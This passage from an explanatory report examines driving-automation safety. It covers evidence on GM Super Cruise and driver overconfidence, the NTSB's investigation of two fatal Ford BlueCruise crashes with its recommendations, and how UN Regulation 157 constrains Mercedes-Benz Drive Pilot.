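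Hard braking is more frequent, so it is easier to study. In the CT6 data, the odds of hard braking were 42% lower with Super Cruise on than in matched driving without it. But adaptive cruise control alone lowered the odds by 40% compared with manual driving, so keeping a steady gap may explain most of the improvement.

GM reported no accidents in more than 160 million miles by early 2024, according to ABI Research's *General Motors Almost Doubles Super Cruise Coverage*. Leslie and colleagues had already found a rear-end crash close to a period of Super Cruise use, but could not determine the system's role. GM may have meant only crashes it attributed to Super Cruise, and manufacturers do not learn of every crash. A newer study with the University of Michigan covers about 12 million vehicles, but the results GM (2026) announced concern crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking and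 include no figure for Super Cruise.

### Does partial automation reduce crashes at all?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have studied this question with Nissan and BMW cars. HLDI examined insurance claims for damage to other people's property. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer such claims than those without it, and BMWs with it had 13% fewer. BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, possibly because they came with better emergency braking. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction for either make.

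Insurance claims include many scrapes in car parks, where partial automation is irrelevant. For IIHS, Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states and counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on limited-access roads. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, a Level 2 system, had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with emergency braking alone, and 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with only lane-departure warning and prevention. Both differences were of borderline statistical significance.

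Something other than automation probably explains much of this gap, such as better headlights or more careful owners. The differences were even larger on roads with limits of 35 mph or less (43% for rear-end crashes and 31% for lane departures), where drivers seldom use ProPILOT and its steering works only behind another vehicle. For BMW, partial automation made no significant difference to lane-departure crashes. IIHS president David Harkey called the technology "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS (2024)).

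Neither the Nissan nor the BMW system had a geofence, and both required hands on the wheel, so the studies do not test GM's design. They suggest where a geofence could help, though. If partial automation does little to prevent crashes on motorways, any benefit from a geofence must come from keeping the automation off other roads. Measuring that benefit would require comparing similar cars with the same driver monitoring, some with a geofence and some without.

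IIHS rated driver monitoring and other safeguards in 14 partial automation systems in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Only a Lexus system earned an "acceptable" rating, so GM's was "marginal" at best, despite its driver-monitoring camera. The ratings cover the design of the safeguards and do not measure crashes.

### The owners most willing to stop watching

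*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) provides the most relevant evidence on whether a geofence makes drivers overconfident. It reports a survey of 604 regular users in the United States, conducted by phone and online between January and November 2021. Of these, 200 used Super Cruise, 202 used ProPILOT Assist and 202 used Autopilot.

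Asked whether they were comfortable letting the car drive without having to watch the road, 53% of Super Cruise users said yes, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users. The researchers then asked those who said yes where they felt comfortable doing so. Converted into approximate shares of all users, the answers were:

| Comfortable not watching | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
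|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Limited-access highways, free-flowing traffic | 50% | 32% | 9% |
| Major roads with traffic lights, free-flowing traffic | 7% | 21% | 4% |
| Low-speed local roads | 12% | 18% | 2% |
| Bad weather | 3% | 5% | 2% |

Super Cruise users were the most confident group, but mainly about the roads GM had designed the system for. Autopilot users were more willing to stop watching on roads with traffic lights. One would expect this pattern if a geofence shows drivers where to trust the automation but also leads them to trust it too much there. A driver may assume that the system would not engage on an unsuitable road.

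Users' reported behaviour matched their confidence. With Super Cruise on, 54% said they at least sometimes looked away from the road for more than a few seconds, compared with 12% when driving without it. The figures were 44% and 19% for Autopilot, and 22% and 10% for ProPILOT. The driver-facing camera did not prevent this. Of those who had received a reminder while doing something else, only 7% of Super Cruise users said they now did such things less often, compared with 36% of Autopilot users and 34% of ProPILOT users.

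There are several other possible explanations for the differences:

- **Hands-free driving.** Only Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which makes it easier to text or eat and may suggest that the system needs less supervision.
- **Steering.** ProPILOT keeps assisting while the driver steers within the lane, whereas Super Cruise pauses and Autopilot switches off. Drivers who share the steering may stay more involved.
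- **Names.** Torque News points to the names of the systems, which NHTSA also raised in its Autopilot investigation.
- **Owners and survey method.** About 61% of the Super Cruise users were 55 or older, compared with 31% of the Autopilot users. The researchers reached 90% of the Super Cruise group by phone, but only a third of the Autopilot group.

Reliability could also contribute to overconfidence, but it is not enough to explain it. A geofence keeps a system off roads where it would fail more often, and only 25% of Super Cruise users had ever had to intervene suddenly because the car did something unexpected, compared with 48% of Autopilot users. But the figure for ProPILOT was 23%, and its users were by far the least willing to stop watching.

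The survey cannot establish that the geofence raised confidence, because it covered only three systems and they differ in many ways. A later IIHS survey of 1,260 owners included Ford's BlueCruise, which also allows hands-free driving under certain conditions but, unlike Super Cruise, keeps assisting while the driver steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* favours the steering explanation. If that explanation is right, GM could make drivers more attentive by changing how Super Cruise responds to their steering, without removing the geofence.

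## Ford BlueCruise: two fatal crashes inside the permitted domain

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that Ford introduced in 2021. Like Super Cruise, it offers hands-free driving only on approved highways and uses a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and the other in Philadelphia, killing three people in total.

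Both cars were on highways that Ford had approved, so the geofence could not have prevented either crash. The NTSB investigated the crashes together and reported in March 2026. It approved of the geofence but criticised how Ford handled speed, emergency braking and driver monitoring.

### Hands-free and hands-required driving

BlueCruise has two modes, and the geofence applies to only one of them:

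| | Hands-free | Hands-required |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | "Blue Zone" highways only | No restriction on road type |
| Maximum cruise speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |
| Checks on the driver | Camera | Camera and steering wheel torque |

Blue Zones are limited-access highways that Ford has mapped in detail and whose lane widths and curve radii meet its criteria. Hope (2025) reports in *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford’s BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech* that they cover 97% of controlled-access highways.

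Before either mode can engage, the car must detect lane markings on both sides and be centred between them, and the driver must be looking at the road and applying some torque to the wheel. In hands-free mode the driver can then let go, while in hands-required mode the first warning appears after 15 seconds without torque. Both modes require a minimum lane width and limit how sharply the road may bend. Hands-free driving also requires a subscription.

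When a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, BlueCruise switches to hands-required mode and continues to steer. Outside the Blue Zones, a Mach-E can steer itself on most roads with suitable lane markings, as the Tesla did at Williston. On those roads, Ford relies on the camera and the torque sensor to keep the driver involved. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford counted 2,539,962 Ford and Lincoln vehicles with partial automation, most of which have Lane Centering Assist, a hands-on system with no hands-free mode.

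In both BlueCruise modes, the camera software starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. After five seconds the car displays a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look back at the road, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. A 0.2-second glance at the road normally resets the timer.

### San Antonio, February 2024

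At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a 2022 Mach-E east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio. He was heading home to Houston and following navigation directions to a charging station. The road was straight, dry and lit, with a speed limit of 70 mph, and BlueCruise was holding the car at about 75 mph in hands-free mode.

A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle of three lanes. The Ford hit it from behind at 74.7 mph. The Honda overturned, and its 56-year-old driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered to avoid the crash.

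Investigators could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but alcohol may have contributed. Its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit. The Honda's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, and at least some of its lights were probably on before the impact. A driver on that stretch could have seen it from about 1,300 feet away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman driving ahead of the Ford saw it and changed lanes between 5 and 15 seconds before the crash, by her own estimates.

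The Ford driver was looking mainly at the screen in the centre of the dashboard. The camera recorded where his eyes were during the last five seconds:

| Looking at | Duration |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He therefore looked at the road for one second in total, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. People are poor at spotting rare hazards in glances this short. In experiments by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, which the NTSB cites, only 1% of the road scenes contained a hazard. People who got only a brief look at each scene missed 57% of the hazards, even though they were sudden and obvious.

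Each time the driver glanced at the road, he still looked long enough to reset the timer. The car gave no alert in the last five seconds, and the software classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

The system had warned the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each warning meant that he had been looking away for at least five seconds. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The data firmly support only about 10 seconds, which is still a third of the time, because most of the period that led to the first warning must have come before those 30 seconds.

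The driver told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience with the car as a factor. It attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on BlueCruise, and found that the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed.

People also look at navigation screens when they drive without automation, but at 75 mph they would find it hard to look away for four seconds out of five without drifting out of the lane. BlueCruise kept the car centred, so the driver had no drift to alert him that he was looking away too much. Overreliance is therefore a more convincing explanation here than at Delray Beach, where the NTSB had no record of the driver's gaze.

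### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving another 2022 Mach-E north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The highway was under reconstruction, and the state had reduced the speed limit from 55 to 45 mph. No workers were present. The lanes were 11 feet wide instead of the usual 12, which was still wide enough for a Blue Zone.

A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, according to the police, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford, in hands-free mode, hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was probably getting out of his car. As in San Antonio, the Ford did not brake or swerve before the impact.

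The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A later test also found THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. She told the police that the car was in "auto drive" mode and that she had been going no faster than 64 mph.

The camera software classified the driver as looking at the road, with high confidence, throughout the last five seconds before the impact. But the only picture the car saved, taken two seconds before the impact, shows her holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that it was probably a phone and that she was probably using it. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators never obtained the phone.

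At that speed, she had little time to react. On that curve, a driver with an unobstructed view could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, which is about five seconds of travel at 71 mph and about eight at 45 mph. Assuming a 1.5-second reaction time and hard braking, a car needs roughly 380 feet to stop from 72 mph and 190 feet from 45 mph.

She may not have had the full 524 feet, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her could have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them. The Ford's data suggest that the Genesis was already in the next lane two seconds before the crash, when the Ford was about 210 feet from the Elantra. Even if the stopped cars became visible only then, a driver with quick reactions could have stopped just in time from 45 mph, but not from 72 mph.

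The NTSB attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment and to distraction that stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Speeding and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise contributed. A drunk driver with a phone could easily have had the same crash in a car without automation, so Philadelphia is weaker evidence than San Antonio that BlueCruise made the driver inattentive. It is stronger evidence about speed, because BlueCruise held the car at 27 mph over the limit while allowing her to keep her hands off the wheel.

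### Why the cars did not brake

Two functions might have slowed the Fords: adaptive cruise control, which is part of BlueCruise, and automatic emergency braking, which is separate.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. (NHTSA gives the threshold as 62 mph, but both cars were well above either figure.) "Stationary" here means the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving. BlueCruise can therefore follow a car that brakes to a halt, but at high speed it does not respond to one that had already stopped when the sensors first detected it.

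Ford's reason was the risk of false alarms. At high speed, a car must detect obstacles from far away, and at that distance the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car. A car that brakes suddenly on a motorway because of a false alarm endangers the traffic behind it.

Emergency braking has no such speed cut-off, but it needs strong agreement between the radar and the camera. In Philadelphia, the Elantra first registered as a stationary vehicle in the combined sensor data 0.4 seconds before the impact. The software's confidence rating was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and braking requires a 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored this information recorded nothing, so it is unknown whether the car detected the Honda.

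Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar and camera systems to respond in conditions like these: a stationary vehicle, high speed and darkness. Yet Ford allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph, including at night. Between 65 and 80 mph, the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles by design and the emergency braking was unreliable in the dark, so preventing a collision depended on the driver.

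Ford also allowed that driver to look away for five seconds before the first alert. A car at 75 mph covers 550 feet in that time. If the driver then takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes hard, the car stops about 960 feet from where the driver looked away. A driver could have stopped in time at San Antonio, where the view was 1,300 feet, but not on the curve at Philadelphia. On some Blue Zone roads, a driver could therefore obey every alert and still be unable to stop for a broken-down car.

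Drivers could hardly have learned this from the manual. In it, Ford warned that cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but did not mention the 65 mph threshold. Ford also wrote that emergency braking could detect vehicles, including stationary ones, up to the car's maximum speed, but warned that it performed less well at night. The stated domain did not include the threshold, and no enforced limit made up for the omission. In complaints to Ford and NHTSA, owners often wrote that they had not expected cruise control to keep driving towards a stopped or slow vehicle, and that they had to brake hard or emergency braking activated.

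The obvious remedy is to limit hands-free driving to speeds at which the cruise control still responds. But on a 70 mph highway, a car limited to 65 mph may be slower than the traffic around it. Drivers could also avoid the limit by switching to hands-required mode, which uses the same cruise control and goes up to 113 mph, so the limit would have to cover both modes.

It is uncertain whether a lower maximum speed would have prevented either crash. Even below 65 mph, the cruise control has to recognise an object as a hazard, and in Philadelphia the car had barely detected the Elantra before hitting it. But a lower speed would have given the driver and the sensors more time. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the Philadelphia car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or to make the crash less severe.

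Safety ratings did not reveal this gap to buyers. The Mach-E did well in emergency braking tests by NHTSA, IIHS and Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars. But when Ford built these cars, the top speed in those tests for approaching a stopped vehicle was about 50 mph. Euro NCAP has since begun to test cruise control separately, at up to 81 mph towards stationary vehicles, but it had not tested the Mach-E this way.

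A US standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 will narrow the gap. From September 2029, most new cars must be able to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the emergency brakes must activate, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car. The NTSB calculated that if a car at 74 mph began to brake where a car at 62 mph would have to brake to avoid an obstacle, it would still hit the obstacle, but at about 39 mph. Using crash data from Doecke and colleagues, the NTSB estimated that this reduction in speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

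### What the camera accepted as attention

The camera software failed to recognise inattention in both crashes, for different reasons.

In the San Antonio crash, the problem was that the software timed each glance separately, while the danger came from the pattern of glances. Each of the driver's last three looks at the screen lasted less than two seconds, which is within the limit that NHTSA recommends for a single glance at a device in the car.

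In the Philadelphia crash, the problem was the phone's position. In November 2024, investigators seated a man about as tall as the driver behind the wheel of a parked Mach-E and matched his posture to the saved picture. When he looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, upright or sideways, the software classed him as looking through the windscreen. When he looked at the same spot with no phone there, it correctly classed him as looking at the instruments. The test used only one driver, but it showed that the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without triggering an alert.

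The NTSB compared Ford's system with the criteria that Euro NCAP uses for its top ratings:

| | Mach-E in the crashes | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated looks away |
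| Phone held at the wheel | Not detected | Detection required |

IIHS also tests whether a monitoring system detects that the driver is holding a phone-shaped object. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent requirement.

Under the European criteria, the San Antonio driver's 0.4-second glances at the road would not have reset the count of his looks away. The system would probably have warned him again, although nobody knows where he was looking between eight and five seconds before the crash. He had already returned to the screen after two alerts, and a third might have had no lasting effect. But if it had made him look at the road for two seconds, he would have had a much better chance of noticing the Honda.

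Ford did not design its camera to detect drowsiness or drunkenness, so the NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that all new cars detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Congress had required a rule on such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline.

### The NTSB's judgement of Ford's design

The NTSB called the restriction to Blue Zones "a beneficial safety implementation" because it does not depend on drivers obeying the manual. It also preferred Ford's camera to systems that measure only torque. It considered cooperative steering potentially beneficial too. This feature lets drivers make small corrections without switching the automation off, which can keep them involved, but neither driver was using it before their crash.

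The NTSB contrasted Ford's design with Tesla's, which relied on drivers to judge where to use the automation and on steering-wheel torque to check that they were engaged. It had not sent Ford recommendation H-17-41, on enforced limits, because Ford made no Level 2 cars in 2017. The NTSB compared the designs, not their crash rates, and the Fords were newer than the Teslas.

Ford's geofence would have prevented a Mach-E from using hands-free mode on the roads where the Williston and Delray Beach crashes happened, because both had crossing traffic. Hands-required mode could probably have steered the car on either road. The NTSB noted that this mode could operate in "potentially unsuitable conditions" and called its 113 mph maximum "clearly excessive", though neither issue played a part in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes.

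It found four faults in how Ford had put BlueCruise together, in addition to the weaknesses of the camera software:

- **Work zones.** Hands-free driving remained available where roadworks had reduced the speed limit, and BlueCruise did not become stricter about speed or attention there.
- **Optional speed control.** Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control adjusts the cruise speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise could run without it.
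- **A wide speed tolerance.** Even with that function on, the driver could set the car to travel 20 mph above the limit.
- **Optional emergency braking.** A driver could switch off emergency braking and continue to use BlueCruise.

Some of these faults relate more closely to the deaths than others. Neither driver had switched off emergency braking, and it did not respond in either crash, so making it compulsory would have made no difference. Requiring it is still sensible for situations the braking can handle.

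The speed faults mattered more, at least in Philadelphia. The NTSB inferred that the driver was not using the intelligent speed function, because 72 mph was above the 65 mph maximum that the function would have allowed in a 45 mph zone. That is likely but not certain, because Ford's map still showed a limit of 55 mph. The camera should have read the roadside signs and overridden the map, but if the camera had missed them, the function would have allowed speeds up to 75 mph. Ford did not record whether the function was on.

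In either case, the function as Ford designed it would have had little effect. It could have held the car to 45 mph only if Ford had made it compulsory, the camera had read the signs correctly, and the tolerance had been zero. In San Antonio, the car was about 5 mph over the limit, so a stricter tolerance would have made less difference.

### Six recommendations and Ford's reply

On 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) sent letters with six recommendations and asked for replies within 90 days:

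- **H-26-1**, to the US Department of Transportation: issue guidelines for Level 2 systems. They should cover the combined use of safety features, designs that keep drivers engaged, the risks of complacency and misuse, and maximum speeds "based on overall system capabilities".
- **H-26-2**, to NHTSA: require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of crashes that it has to report.
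- **H-26-3**, to NHTSA: require these cars to record data about the automation, including driver alerts and system faults.
- **H-26-4**, to NHTSA: require driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone in front of it, and issues alerts early enough to limit the time that drivers look away.
- **H-26-5**, to Ford: make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new vehicles.
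- **H-26-6**, to Ford: allow BlueCruise in new vehicles only with emergency braking on, and set speed tolerances that suit the system's capabilities, the traffic and the road.

H-26-1 comes closest to correcting the mismatch between speed and braking, since it would tie the maximum speed to what the car can detect and stop for. But it would do so through guidelines, which manufacturers could ignore. Under H-26-6, Ford would consider BlueCruise's capabilities when deciding how far drivers may exceed the limit, but would not have to lower the 80 mph maximum. None of the six recommendations would have Ford restrict the roads on which hands-required mode can operate. Both recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, so following them would not change the Mach-Es already on the road.

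The two recommendations about data respond to problems the investigators themselves encountered. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Its cars were not set up to send it the information that would have identified such crashes, including whether the airbags had deployed. The police could not have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help.

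Such gaps help explain why manufacturers' crash counts are hard to compare. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 Level 2 crashes to NHTSA and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total from all manufacturers. Tesla's cars were the source of 83% of its reports, while Ford listed its data connection as the source for only two of its 35.

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in the announcement of the findings, "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology" (NTSB, 2026). According to CBT News, Ford responded that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol and that it would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford does not appear to have published a formal reply.

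Ford's point about alcohol is fair for the Philadelphia crash but does not apply to the San Antonio crash, where an officer checked the driver for intoxication and found no signs of it, although there was no blood test. The two weaknesses in the camera software are also unrelated to alcohol, since a sober driver can glance repeatedly at a screen or hold a phone above the wheel.

### NHTSA investigation EA25001

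NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise on 25 April 2024, after the two fatal crashes. On 17 January 2025 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA25001, which covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from the 2021 to 2024 model years.

By then, NHTSA had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents involving BlueCruise or Ford's other partial automation. Besides the two fatal crashes, it found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise and two involved other models with Lane Centering Assist, so Ford's difficulty with stationary vehicles extends beyond hands-free driving.

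NHTSA concluded that the system's limits at highway speed and at night appeared to be factors in the collisions. It said it would test vehicles and examine how well drivers can respond when a situation exceeds those limits. As in the Autopilot investigation, the agency is looking at both how people use the system and whether it works as designed. In June 2025 it sent Ford *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, asking for more information about BlueCruise.

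As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed EA25001, and Ford does not appear to have recalled BlueCruise. A recall could cover cars already on the road, which the NTSB's recommendations to Ford do not.

Ford customers had driven 1 billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise by autumn 2026, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. The rate of fatal crashes may be higher than two in that distance, because Ford did not learn of either known crash from the car itself and may have missed others. Ford has meanwhile continued to expand the system. The latest version allows hands-free driving while towing a trailer on the 2027 F-150 pickup, and a vehicle with a heavy trailer generally needs more room to stop.

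## Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot: conditions of use required by law

Drive Pilot is a Level 3 motorway system that Mercedes-Benz began selling in Germany in 2022 and in California and Nevada in late 2023. While it is on, the person in the driver's seat may watch a film or read, so the car itself has to detect any conditions that the automation can't handle.

In Germany, Drive Pilot had to meet a UN regulation that sets conditions for engaging the automation. California set its conditions in a permit. In both places the system at first worked only in slow daytime traffic on approved motorways in good weather, and few people bought it. Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class in January 2026.

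### Why the driver cannot be the safeguard

When a car drives into thickening fog, a Level 2 driver should notice and take over. A Level 3 driver who is answering email may not look up for several minutes, and the rules allow this. Leaving the choice of conditions to the driver, as Tesla does with Autopilot, would therefore give no protection once the drive has begun.

Mercedes designed Drive Pilot accordingly. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), a safety report partly written before the launch, states that the system will not engage outside its domain "even if the driver tries to turn it on". It also states that Drive Pilot does not rely on the driver to deal with an urgent hazard, even after asking the driver to take over.

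The driver's remaining duties include staying awake, belted and within reach of the wheel and pedals. Mercedes-Benz's US manual, the *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), also tells drivers to take over if they notice an evident failure. It warns that, in rare cases, Drive Pilot may not react when another road user touches the car, and so may not ask the driver to take over.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

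UN Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021, and 57 parties now apply it, according to the United Nations. It covers "automated lane keeping systems", which drive a car along a motorway without the driver's supervision. A manufacturer has to demonstrate the system to independent assessors and obtain approval before selling it.

Under the amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the system may become active only if the driver deliberately switches it on and all of these conditions hold:

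- The driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over.
- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists, and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.
- The environment and infrastructure allow the system to operate.
- The system has passed its self-check and has no fault that affects its operation.
- The recorder that logs who was driving is working.

If any condition stops holding, the system must normally ask the driver to take over at once. The car can count the driver as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a conscious head movement. Otherwise it must give a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. These checks establish that someone is awake and able to respond, which is easier than establishing that a Level 2 driver is paying attention to the road.

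The regulation specifies the type of road but not the weather. It has no rule about daylight and sets no maximum rainfall. The manufacturer decides how the car will detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and how it will respond, and the assessors judge whether these measures are adequate.

### The takeover request and the minimal risk manoeuvre

When the system reaches a limit, it follows a fixed sequence:

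1. It issues a takeover request with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Films and other entertainment on the car's screens stop.
2. Within four seconds it escalates the request and adds a warning that the driver can feel.
3. If the driver has not responded, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The hazard lights come on and the car brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s².
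4. The driver cannot use the system again until the next time the car is started.

The car has to keep driving safely throughout. Only a severe failure allows it to start the manoeuvre immediately.

For a limit that the car knows about in advance, such as the end of the approved road, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. The distance this takes can be calculated from ten seconds of travel at constant speed followed by braking at 4 m/s²:

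| Speed | Required forward sensor range | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance | Warning distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 46 m | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 95 km/h (59 mph) | 83 m | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h (81 mph) | 150 m | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The warning distance is several times the minimum sensor range at every speed, so a Level 3 car needs a map to meet this rule. The map may not help with unexpected limits. A car at 95 km/h that detects unmapped roadworks 83 metres ahead will reach them in about three seconds, well before the driver's ten seconds are up, so it has to brake or steer safely through them on its own.

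These distances also help explain the original speed limit of 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records that an amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the maximum to 130 km/h from January 2023. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during the minimal risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Stopping in the lane is much more dangerous in fast traffic than in a traffic jam.

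The regulation also requires the system to stop for a stationary vehicle at any operating speed. BlueCruise would not have met this requirement, because at high speed its cruise control did not respond to vehicles that were already stationary. If rain shortens the sensors' range or makes the road slippery, the regulation requires the car to lower its maximum speed accordingly. The NTSB has so far only recommended guidelines on matching speed to capability for Level 2 cars in the United States.

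### Drive Pilot's conditions and how the car checks them

Mercedes enforces the location limit with a high-definition map and two methods of finding the car's position. One uses satellite signals with live corrections. The other compares the signs, poles and guardrails that the sensors detect with those stored on the map. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Mercedes's head of automated driving put the accuracy at better than one metre. This accuracy helps the system distinguish a motorway from an ordinary road running beside it.

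The main conditions in the US manual and in the Mercedes-Benz manual for the first European version are very similar:

| Condition | Drive Pilot's limit | How the car checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Approved motorway with at least two lanes and separated traffic | Map, satellite position and landmarks |
| Speed | 60 km/h in Germany at first, 95 km/h from 2025; 40 mph in the US | Car's own speed measurement |
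| Vehicle ahead | At a suitable distance | Radar, lidar and cameras |
| Lane markings | Detectable, though the map can bridge short gaps | Cameras and map |
| Light | No use in darkness | Probably cameras or a light sensor |
| Rain and snow | No use if precipitation is too heavy for the system | Moisture sensor in the wheel arch, and checks on sensor performance |
| Temperature | No use when it is too cold | Probably the outside thermometer |
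| Tunnels | None ahead | Mainly the map |
| Roadworks | None ahead, with some later exceptions in the US | Sensors and live traffic data |
| Emergency vehicles | None approaching with siren or lights on | Microphones and cameras |
| Driver | Head and both eyes visible, belt fastened | Driver camera and belt sensor |

Smaller conditions can also block the system, including a roof rack, very dark sunglasses or too little washer fluid.

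The manuals don't state the temperature or rainfall at which Drive Pilot becomes unavailable. Tesla's warnings about fog were similarly vague, which was a serious weakness because drivers had to apply them. The Mercedes applies the limits itself, so a driver who doesn't know them is inconvenienced but not endangered, as long as the sensors work.

Mercedes also compares radar readings with those from lidar and a stereo camera to filter out the false alarms that led Ford to ignore stationary objects at high speed. It duplicates the steering, the brakes and the power supply so that the car can still be controlled if one of them fails.

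When Drive Pilot switches off, UN Regulation 157 prohibits the car from automatically switching to a function that keeps steering or controlling its speed. In the United States, the Level 2 functions can come on when the driver turns Drive Pilot off with its buttons, if the driver had already selected them. The driver could then think that the car was still responsible for watching the road. Mercedes tries to prevent this by using turquoise lights for Drive Pilot and green ones for Level 2.

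Honda and BMW also started with slow traffic. From 2021, Honda leased 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a Level 3 system that worked in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h. BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 on the 7 Series in Germany in 2024, with the same 60 km/h limit as the first Drive Pilot. BMW's system could operate in the dark, so Mercedes chose its daylight limit without the UN regulation requiring it.

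### One commute with Drive Pilot

An invented commute in Los Angeles illustrates what these limits mean for a customer. The trip is 25 miles long and takes 50 minutes on a dry, bright morning:

| Stretch | Miles | Minutes | Can Drive Pilot engage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets at both ends | 4 | 14 | No, wrong type of road |
| Freeway at 65 mph | 13 | 12 | No, too fast |
| Freeway roadworks at 20 mph | 1 | 3 | No, roadworks |
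| Freeway traffic jam at 20 mph | 7 | 21 | Yes, behind another car |

Drive Pilot covers 28% of the trip's distance but 42% of its time, because it works where traffic is slowest. It covers none of the trip on a winter evening after dark.

Suppose the driver makes 440 such trips a year. Darkness rules out a third of the evening trips, and rain or cold rules out a tenth of the remaining trips. That leaves 330 trips, or about 115 hours and 2,300 miles with the system on. At the US subscription price of $2,500 a year, each hour costs about $22, on top of the price of the equipment.

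On the same roads, the faster German version of Drive Pilot could also cover the 13 fast miles if the driver joined the right-hand lane behind a car travelling at 55 mph. This would raise Drive Pilot's share of the distance to 80% and add about two minutes to the trip.

### Approvals, prices and the number of cars

Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, approved Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in December 2021. The approval covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and Mercedes counted more than 13,100 km of suitable German motorway, according to DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design*.

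In December 2024 the KBA approved the 95 km/h version of Drive Pilot. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) lists a price from €5,950 and a free update for existing owners. heise online's *Autonomous driving* reports that this version works in flowing traffic in the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle. Driving in that lane probably makes it easier for the car to reach the hard shoulder in an emergency.

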